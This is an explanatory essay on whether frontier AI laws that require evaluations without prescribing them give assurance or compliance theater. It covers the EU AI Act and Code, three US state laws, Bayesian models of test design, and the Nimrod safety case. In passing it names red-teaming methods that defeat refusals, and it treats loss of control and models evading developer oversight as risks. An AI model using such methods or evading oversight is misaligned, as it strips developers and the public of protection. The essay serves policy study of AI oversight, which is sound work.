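# Do AI laws that require evaluations without prescribing them produce real assurance or compliance theater?

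## What the laws require and what they leave open

Several jurisdictions now require developers of the most powerful AI models to examine them for severe dangers, or at least to publish how they would do so. The European Union did this in its AI Act of 2024. California passed a law in September 2025, New York finalized the text of its law in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. Legislators had a few dangers in mind: models that help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out major cyberattacks, or escape their developer's control. The laws give much less detail on how a company should find out whether its model can do these things, and none specifies the tests a company must run or the score that would count as safe.

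An open-ended duty requires an evaluation, or a plan for one, and leaves the method largely to the developer. A prescribed test is one whose content, procedure or pass mark is fixed by a law, a regulator or an official standard. Critics of open-ended duties fear compliance theater, which is activity that satisfies the law and looks like a safety check but gives little information about the danger. Defenders hope for assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a model's risk is as low as its developer claims. In practice, they disagree about how much a passed evaluation should lower anyone's estimate of the danger. The answer depends first on what the law required the company to do.

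### Evaluations, red teams and compute thresholds

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators start with a danger, such as the model helping a novice produce a pathogen, and look for a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one. The proxy may be a set of exam-style questions, a piece of software with a hidden flaw for the model to exploit, or a human uplift study, in which one group of volunteers works with the model's help and another without it. Evaluators usually run the model on the task many times, because its answers to the same question can vary between runs. They then score the outputs and compare the result with a human expert's score, an earlier model's score, or a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said the model will need further safeguards.

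Adversarial testing, which practitioners call red-teaming, is an attempt to make a model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards. Testers rephrase a request that the model has refused, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or retrain a copy of the model until it stops refusing. The result depends heavily on who the testers are. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers who find none may have missed one that other testers, or more time, would have revealed.

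*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation and risk assessment, which people often confuse. In a risk assessment, an organisation identifies possible harms in advance, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides what it will accept. In an evaluation, someone runs the system to see whether a given failure occurs, how often and under which conditions. The American statutes refer mostly to assessment, which a company can do from published literature and expert opinion without running its model.

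Legislators also used training compute, the number of elementary arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to pick out the models that matter. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The three state laws set their threshold at more than 10^26. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would reach the European threshold in about twelve days and the American one in a little under four months.

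Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know the figure early and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But it measures danger only loosely, since two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they know about virology or hacking. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and keeps a public comparison of these laws. The state laws give regulators no such discretion, but most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue.

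### The European duty to evaluate

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act comes closer than any other provision in these laws to a direct order to test. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing aimed at identifying and mitigating systemic risks. The Act defines systemic risk, roughly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely and do serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

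A provider that ran no evaluation would break the law, and so would one that evaluated its model but never tested it adversarially. The Act gives little detail beyond that, and CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out its requirements. El Filali and Bedar argue that the Act legally requires providers to evaluate their models without specifying what evaluation technically means, which leaves providers to define their own duty.

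The requirements that a protocol be standardised and that it reflect the state of the art can conflict. A protocol is standardised when many parties follow the same procedure, so that scores from different laboratories are comparable. Agreeing on that procedure takes time, but a state-of-the-art protocol has to be recent. A protocol can meet both requirements in a mature field, where a standards body revises its procedure every few years and the science moves no faster than that. AI evaluation changes more quickly. El Filali and Bedar describe benchmarks (fixed test sets with automatic scoring) whose useful life has shrunk from years to months, as new models come to answer nearly everything on them. By the time a benchmark is common enough to count as a standard, it may no longer distinguish between the best models.

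To standardise a test, a protocol would also have to specify the set-up as well as the questions. El Filali and Bedar point out that small choices in the set-up, such as the format of the prompt or even the spacing of the text, can shift a model's score substantially. For AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, the set-up also includes the files, software and instructions that the agent starts with.

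The more natural reading of Article 55(1)(a) is that it requires using the best available methods and making them repeatable by others. The Code of Practice in effect adopts this reading. On a narrower reading, the duty would apply only where an agreed protocol already exists, and would therefore require very little for several of the gravest risks.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can use the Code, a voluntary document that the Commission published on July 10, 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting and took comments from companies, civil society and academics over several rounds. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter and that Meta has declined.

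The chapter leaves signatories little room to choose which risks to address. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists four that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber operations; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks of their own model, using a process the chapter describes.

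It is looser on methods. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk. These must include some open-ended testing, in which evaluators probe for behaviour they did not expect. The measure gives examples of methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations, but makes none of them compulsory. It does not use the word "standardised", which is prominent in the Act. The drafters kept the Act's reference to the state of the art but replaced the agreed protocols it calls for with a general standard of scientific quality.

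The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the methods that best assess and mitigate systemic risk at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The first definition lets the regulated companies, of which there are only a handful, set the baseline. The second partly limits that power, because a signatory cannot prove that its tests are state of the art by showing that its competitors run the same ones. It has to look at the research frontier. Competent researchers disagree about where that frontier lies, particularly for loss of control, and the Code has no list to settle the question. However, a signatory must record why it chose a given method and produce that record if the AI Office asks.

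"Appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter, means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of systemic risk assessment" or mitigation, whether the means are best practices, the state of the art or something newer. Under this definition, a test that could not reveal the danger would not be appropriate, however well a company ran it, because it would not suit the purpose. The word "necessary" also gives a company grounds to stop once further testing would add nothing. According to an introductory recital, appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

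The Code's most demanding standard is "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Evaluations must meet it in the full assessment before a model goes on the market.

- **Internal validity** means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine it.
- **External validity** means that the result can serve, with suitable calibration, as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.
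- **Reproducibility** means that others who use the same data, code and conditions obtain consistent results.

Suppose a developer gives its model 20 multiple-choice questions on laboratory technique and the model answers half of them correctly. Sampling error alone puts a margin of about 22 percentage points on either side of that score, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 30 to over 70 per cent. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 5 points. The glossary lists sample size as a mark of internal validity, along with repeated runs under different conditions and a check that the test questions did not leak into the training data. None of these would help with external validity if scores on such questions turned out to be a poor predictor of whether a novice using the model could succeed in a laboratory. Reproducibility would not help either, since another team could get the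 same score from the same unsuitable test.

These definitions make the Code much stricter than the Act's wording. A company that ran one small question set once, and kept no record of how, would find it hard to call its evaluation rigorous. But the glossary lists only examples of how a provider may show validity, and the provider chooses among them. External validity is the loosest of the three. A company may support a claim of external validity by documenting its test environment and how it differs from the real world. That documentation is useful to a reader, but the Code sets no limit on how large the difference may be.

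Between full assessments, a signatory must keep checking its models at trigger points it chooses, using what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, which need not meet the requirements on rigour, effort or staffing. In a full assessment, the Code asks signatories to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would. The Code also lets each signatory define the level of risk it considers acceptable.

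### Whether following the Code is enough

Article 55(2) of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. It attaches the presumption of conformity to the harmonised standard. European standardisation bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, and none yet covers general-purpose models. CSET therefore went further than the Act when it wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as proof of compliance. The Code's own statement of objectives says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

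The difference matters for compliance theater because a presumption would protect a company that had carried out every measure on paper, unless a regulator could rebut the presumption. Without one, the AI Office can accept that a signatory followed the Code and still find that its evaluation fell short of Article 55. In practice, CSET's description is closer to the truth. The Commission has announced that it will extend more trust to signatories and focus on whether they keep their commitments, while companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. A non-signatory such as Meta has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission (Article 55, quoted by METR), but the Act does not specify what would be adequate.

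The AI Office could begin enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026, so there is little enforcement practice yet to show how strictly it will interpret them. The EU had amended the Act only weeks earlier through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which was meant to simplify how the Act's rules take effect. METR's comparison, updated four days after the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal, still lists evaluations among providers' duties.

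### From a federal reporting rule to state law

The United States acted earlier, by requiring disclosure. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report to the federal government. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the order did not make release conditional on any particular result. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

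Federal guidance survived, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which El Filali and Bedar cite. This voluntary document calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much evaluation is sufficient. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, Congress had not passed a similar one. The Daily Herald quoted his complaint that Congress and the president had been unwilling to do so.

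A later executive order by Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the California and New York statutes could both conflict with the order. The state duties are still law, however, and are currently the only binding American rules specifically on evaluating frontier models.

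### California, New York and Illinois

The three statutes share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models operate in all three states. The statutes require a company to write a plan that describes its tests and to disclose results, but they do not order it to run a test.

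California's law, SB 53, is the model. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework, the written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The section that imposes this duty does not use the word "test". It requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its own thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its use of third parties to assess such risks. The section also requires the developer, when it deploys a new frontier model, to publish summaries of its assessments under the framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

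California's statute defines the risks a company must look for but leaves the method to the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control.

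SB 53 does, in substance, require assessments. Discussing the parallel provisions in Illinois, METR argues that a duty to disclose the assessments under a framework, and their outcomes, implies a duty to carry them out. A developer must also follow its framework once it has published it, and METR gives the penalty for a breach as up to $1 million per violation. But the company's own framework determines which assessments it must do. A company that promised a controlled uplift study would be legally bound to run one, but it could instead promise only an internal expert review. It is unclear how thin an assessment could become before the state's Attorney General objected.

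The California legislature seems to have wanted firmer requirements than it enacted. It wrote in its findings that some developers do not report consistently enough to protect the public, and that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is required. The operative sections make reporting mandatory but do little to make it standardized or objective, because two companies can comply while measuring different things, with different effort, against thresholds that cannot be compared. Frontier developers below the revenue cutoff must report even less. Their transparency reports cover matters such as release date, languages and intended uses, but need not summarize risk assessments.

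New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the article the legislature had passed in 2025 with one close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten topics, definition of catastrophic risk and summaries of results. However, New York requires the developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording should make a vague framework harder to defend, but neither state requires a particular test.

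The larger difference may come from rulemaking. New York lets an office within its Department of Financial Services adopt regulations to implement the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has regulated cybersecurity for nearly a decade. The office could specify how much detail a framework needs. The additional requirements that the act expressly lists for it to consider concern reporting and publication, so its authority to prescribe test procedures is less certain.

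Illinois signed its law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's verb, "approaches", in its framework provisions and closely follows California's ten topics. It also requires companies to provide their summaries in machine-readable form so that others can verify claims about models more easily. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers, which checks whether a company followed the required procedures and its own framework. The National Law Review (2026) confirms that the signed law contains the audit, and that the framework and audit duties begin only in 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect.

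How much assurance a published result gives its reader depends partly on the law it was produced under. An evaluation by a signatory of the European Code is at least subject to a standard of rigour that the AI Office can invoke against the company. An assessment under the state laws is backed by the company's promise that it did what it had said it would do, and by a prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about the risk. That prohibition has some force, even with its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it applies only to what a company claims. A company that tested little and described that testing accurately would not violate it.

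The table sets out what each law fixes. The European row separates the Act from the Code, because only the Act binds every provider.

| Law | Risks | Methods | Effort | Pass mark | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Act: systemic risks in general. Code: four named risks, plus others the provider identifies | Act: "standardised" and state-of-the-art protocols, with adversarial testing. Code: state-of-the-art methods and rigour; no compulsory list of tests | Act: no figure. Code: state-of-the-art effort to bring out abilities; at least 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations | None; under the Code the provider defines acceptable risk | Act: none in the evaluation clause. Code: independent evaluators, with exceptions |
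| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by three listed routes | None; the developer describes its own approach | None | None; the developer sets its own thresholds | No duty to use any; the developer describes its approach and discloses how far third parties took part |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | None; the developer describes "in detail" how it handles each topic | None | None; the developer sets its own thresholds | Same as California |
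| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | None; the developer describes its own approach | None | None; the developer sets its own thresholds | Same as California, plus a yearly audit of procedural compliance from 2028 |

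## How a duty to test can be met without learning much

None of these laws sets a pass mark, and only the European Code specifies a level of effort. Two developers can therefore obey the law and learn very different amounts about their models. One may search hard for a danger and not find it, while another runs a test that would have given the same result whether or not the danger was there.

The second developer's test is compliance theater, whatever the motive, because a reader can learn so little from it. Theater can come from cynical companies or from people who sincerely believe their product is safe and treat the paperwork as a formality.

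### Theater, fraud and weak tools

Compliance theater doesn't require a false statement. A developer can run the questions it claims to have run, report the score it obtained, and leave readers to infer more safety than any score on those questions could support. Fraud, by contrast, requires a lie or deliberate concealment, as when a developer invents scores or a carmaker programs its engines to run cleanly only during an emissions test.

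Honest testing with weak tools is harder to distinguish from theater because both can produce the same evidence. Suppose the best available test for loss of control would miss most dangerous models. A careful developer runs it and reports that weakness alongside the result. A less careful one runs the same test and announces that its model passed its loss-of-control evaluation. The evidence supports only a little reassurance, which is what the careful developer's readers get, but the other developer's readers probably come away with much more. It is worse if a company chose the weak test when a stronger one was available and practical. Outsiders can recognise this only if they know which tests the developer could have run, and companies have little reason to publish the alternatives they rejected.

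The remedies differ too. Prosecutors can deal with fraud, and researchers may in time improve weak tools. Compliance theater can continue despite both efforts, as long as a developer gets the same credit for an easy test as for a hard one.

### What a pass is worth

The developer of a frontier model chooses the test, pays for it, and stands to lose if the test reveals a danger. A bad result can delay a release, force the company to build expensive safeguards, or give a competitor several months' lead. The developer also knows far more than anyone else about how thorough the test was.

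A small calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the test flags a model that is in fact dangerous. Assume for now that safe models always pass. A model can then pass because it is safe, which has probability 1 − p, or because it is dangerous and the test missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). The danger left after a pass is the second of these as a share of both:

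p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 are dangerous, so that p is 20%.

| Detection rate | Dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Danger left after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 40% | 80 | 120 | 920 | 13% |
| About 56% | 111 | 89 | 889 | 10% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |

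A company whose test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and a company whose test catches 40 per cent can both report that they evaluated a model for this danger and it passed. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous is more than five times as high in the second case. An observer who doesn't know a company's detection rate, and thinks the two rates equally likely, should put that chance at about 8 per cent, which is too low for the weaker test and too high for the stronger one.

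Running more tests does not necessarily help. If two tests each catch 40 per cent of dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they let 36 per cent through, and a model that passes both has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 13 per cent. A report that lists a dozen evaluations may therefore be worth less than a report on a single good one, and readers cannot tell from its length whether it is.

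### Designing a test to be passed

So far d has been a given, but under an open-ended duty the developer chooses it, at least roughly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how a self-interested party would make such a choice, using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must honestly report whatever he finds, but he decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

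The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It then incriminates 60 per cent of all defendants, and exactly half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she reasons correctly, hears no lies and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

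A developer that wants to release its model is in a similar position. Suppose the observer, perhaps a regulator or a large customer, will accept a model if the chance that it is dangerous is no more than 10 per cent. Her starting estimate is 20 per cent, so she refuses an untested model. A developer free to design the test can satisfy her with one that detects only about 56 per cent of dangerous models. That test would pass 889 of the 1,000 models, while one that detects 90 per cent would pass only 820. The assumption that safe models always pass also seems less artificial here, because a developer designing its own test would want any errors to be in its favour.

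In this model, the observer's demands determine the quality of the test. If she tolerated only a 5 per cent risk, the developer would need to catch 79 per cent of dangerous models, and if she tolerated 1 per cent, 96 per cent. The required detection rate also depends on her starting estimate. If she tolerates a 10 per cent risk, she will require a rate of 89 per cent if she initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, but less than 20 per cent if she starts at 12 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a party who would get what he wants anyway gains nothing from providing information. If nobody would refuse a release, the developer in the model does best with a test that reveals nothing. This result is relevant to the American state laws, none of which makes a release depend on a legally fixed score.

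Unlike most readers of an AI evaluation, the judge can see how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow give clinical trials as a realistic case, because researchers must register the design before they enrol patients and a departure from it invalidates the study. AI evaluation is usually less open. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities directly and have to act on scores, incident reports and press coverage. If better tests cost more and the observer cannot see d, running a better test does not make the developer's results more convincing to her. A fully rational observer would therefore assume that the test was poor, and her estimate would hardly move from 20 per cent even after an excellent evaluation.

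Secrecy about the test therefore harms conscientious developers as well as the public. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an interested party gains at least as much from a visible test with an honestly reported result as from any other way of communicating with the same rational audience. Theater benefits a developer mainly when the audience is credulous, or when the law gives credit for a pass regardless of its quality. A visible test would give the observer an accurate idea of the remaining danger, but within the model, a developer that could satisfy her at 56 per cent would still have no reason to aim for 90.

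Someone may also tamper with the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes, under political influence, releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. The firm that reads it cannot tell which has happened. If one evaluation report in four were similarly compromised and always showed a pass, a test that detects 90 per cent of dangerous systems would in effect detect only 67.5 per cent. The chance that a system that passed is dangerous would rise from 2.4 to about 7.5 per cent.

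### Where the model is too simple

Real developers have reasons to test well that the model leaves out. A company that releases one AI system after another cares about its reputation, which an accident shortly after a clean evaluation would damage. This incentive is strongest when harm appears quickly and people can trace it to the system, and weaker for a rare catastrophe or a contribution to a weapons project that stays secret.

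Liability both encourages and discourages thorough testing. A company may have to defend a weak test in court, but a thorough test leaves a written record of warning signs that a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for. Executives who worry more about the lawsuit than about the accident may prefer not to look for those signs.

Some developers want to learn from their tests. They have to decide which safeguards to build, and their staff may care about the truth for its own sake. Evidence from older industries suggests that such attitudes vary a good deal between companies under similar pressure. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports a study by Robert Kagan of pulp and paper mills in four countries. Kagan sorted the mills' management into five styles, ranging from "true believers", who looked for improvements beyond what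 the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal obligations. If AI developers vary like this, the same open-ended duty will produce serious testing at one company and theater at another, though their published reports may look alike.

The model also assumes that developers know more than they do. To measure d, an evaluator would have to run the test on a set of models known to be dangerous and count how many it caught. Few such models exist for the gravest risks, so a developer often has only a rough idea of its own detection rate, and nobody deliberately aims for 56 per cent. The argument still points to a bias, because when two tests are equally defensible, a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the one less likely to flag its model. Even a conscientious company may lean that way, because a more sensitive test often flags more safe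 models too, and each false alarm uses up time and money.

### How procedures become empty without anyone planning it

Sociologists have explained compliance theater without assuming deliberate calculation. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and that these procedures often interfere with the work. An organisation that can give up neither the procedure nor the work displays the procedure and does its daily work by other rules. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. The organisation also avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap. In one of their examples, hospitals account for the patients they treat rather than the patients they cure. An AI company would be decoupled if one team completed the evaluations promised in its safety framework while another had already fixed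 the release date.

Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that regulated companies can end up deciding what a vague law requires. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave American employers little guidance on how to comply. Companies responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper way to obey the law. Over the following decades, Edelman argued, judges came to accept the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked. She thought some of the procedures did protect employees, but objected that courts had stopped checking which ones. Europe's Code of Practice leaves room for AI providers to shape their own obligations in a similar way, because it defines best practice by what providers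 themselves accept.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), his study of the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors often cannot judge directly whether a surgeon operates well or a teacher teaches well, so they check whether the hospital or school has a quality-control system and has kept the records. The organisation then learns to put its effort into being easy to audit. Power called the outcome "rituals of verification", which reassure outsiders but may leave the work itself unexamined.

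These theories explain how an empty procedure can last for years without anyone lying. They are less useful for prediction, because none gives the rate at which open-ended duties become ritual, and a sceptic can apply them after the fact to almost any procedure that fails. Other industries have had open-ended duties for decades, and two bodies of evidence from them support opposite conclusions.

### Planning laws that reduced pollution

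Duties to evaluate AI belong to a wider family of rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation*. Under such a rule, the regulator directs companies to plan towards a public goal and lets them choose how to reach it. Massachusetts, for example, required manufacturers to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, instead of relying on emission limits or particular equipment. The case for this approach resembles the case for leaving AI evaluation to developers. Coglianese and Nash write that managers know best how to change their own organisations, and that some dangers arise from interactions within a company that a uniform rule would do little to address.

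Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether plants ignored these plans, as theories of empty procedure would predict. Fourteen American states adopted laws of this kind for toxic chemicals during the 1990s, so she could compare manufacturing plants in those states with plants elsewhere over time, using data on just over 31,000 plants. She looked at the total quantity of toxic chemicals they released, their efforts to prevent pollution, and the number of chemicals they reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register.

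Plants under the planning laws cut their releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less waste. The second finding helps rule out the possibility that the laws produced only paperwork, because a plant that had only filed a plan would have had no new source reduction to report.

This is fairly good evidence, though it has weaknesses. States chose whether to pass a law, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that also reduced pollution. The plants supply the inventory's figures themselves. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Because the result is an average over thousands of plants, many of them could also have written a plan and done nothing. Coglianese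 and Nash, who are sympathetic to the approach, concluded that its benefits were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make it the mainstay of environmental protection.

### A safety case that became paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The cause was a decades-old design flaw that let fuel reach a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

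The Ministry of Defence had a procedure for finding such flaws. Regulations from 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, a document in which those responsible identify and assess the hazards and argue from evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The duty was open-ended, much like those in the AI laws, because the people writing the safety case chose the evidence and built the argument. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a ministry project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

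That passage comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. Its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at all three organisations. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings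 in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

BAE Systems' silence at those meetings went beyond theater, towards deception. But it succeeded only because the ministry and its adviser treated the exercise as a formality. The Review found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise as a result. In the calculation above, they assumed a very low p and so saw no need for a high d. The exercise would have produced much the same result whatever state the aircraft was in. The Review concluded that preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

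An empty check can do more harm than no check, because people rely on it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling their readers into false security. In the earlier example, an observer who thinks a worthless test has a 90 per cent detection rate will put the chance of danger at 2.4 per cent when it is still 20 per cent, and may relax other precautions.

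Haddon-Cave describes an almost complete case of the decoupling that the sociologists identified. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write the safety case, and few there knew it existed. He also listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices, and the documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted. Audits looked at process rather than substance. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

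Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that it write them in-house, give front-line staff a major role, keep the documents short, and rename them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. The government rejected the new name. It accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations and set up a new Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, according to the authority's presentation *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

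### What separated the two

Bennear's results and the Nimrod case should be compared with care, because Bennear measured an average across thousands of plants, whereas Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod because it had crashed. Safety cases that find a flaw in time do not lead to public inquiries. There is little data like Bennear's on safety cases as a whole, and Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, was still asking which research methods could show whether they work. Spending on safety cases does not show that they work either. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, defends safety-case rules against the suspicion that industry favours them for commercial reasons by replying that compliance was neither cheap nor easy, but the Nimrod's safety case was not cheap either.

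Still, the two duties differed in ways that probably influenced the results. A manager writing a pollution plan looks for what the plant could reduce, and everything they find counts as a success. The team that wrote the Nimrod's safety case set out to show that the aircraft was safe, so each hazard they found counted against the conclusion they were working towards. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York whose advice Haddon-Cave cites, wanted people writing safety cases to argue that the risks are under control and to point out where they are not. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and similarly thought that safety cases in healthcare would do more good by exposing risk than by demonstrating safety to a regulator.

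Plant managers and the public could also compare one year's figures with the next to see whether releases had fallen, but the Nimrod's crews had no comparable measure. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s should have worried people, but each safe flight seemed to confirm that the aircraft was sound.

An honest answer also cost the ministry more than it cost a plant. A plant that wastes less of a chemical may have to buy less of it, so the plan could pay for itself. For the ministry, an honest answer meant expensive work on an ageing aircraft when, according to *The Nimrod Review*, its defence logistics organisation was preoccupied with cutting its output costs by 20 per cent in five years.

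AI developers test their models largely with their own staff, who know the systems as plant managers know their plants. This is an advantage over the consultants Haddon-Cave criticized. In most other respects, AI evaluation is more like the Nimrod case. The harms legislators had in mind are rare, so a developer could not tell from an annual count that its tests were missing something. A company usually evaluates a model it already hopes to release, and a finding of danger costs it money. Bennear's average is encouraging because pollution adds up across thousands of plants, so good work at most of them makes up for inaction at the rest. There are far fewer AI developers, and one dangerous model that passed a poor evaluation could do harm that careful testing at every other company would not offset.

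## Choosing what to test

An evaluation can go wrong before anyone runs the model, when the developer decides what to test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators work out how an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or deals with the risk first. If the model fails the tasks, it passes the evaluation, because the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

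That conclusion is sound only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail at the proxy and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for a system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would think of.

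### From a feared harm to a score

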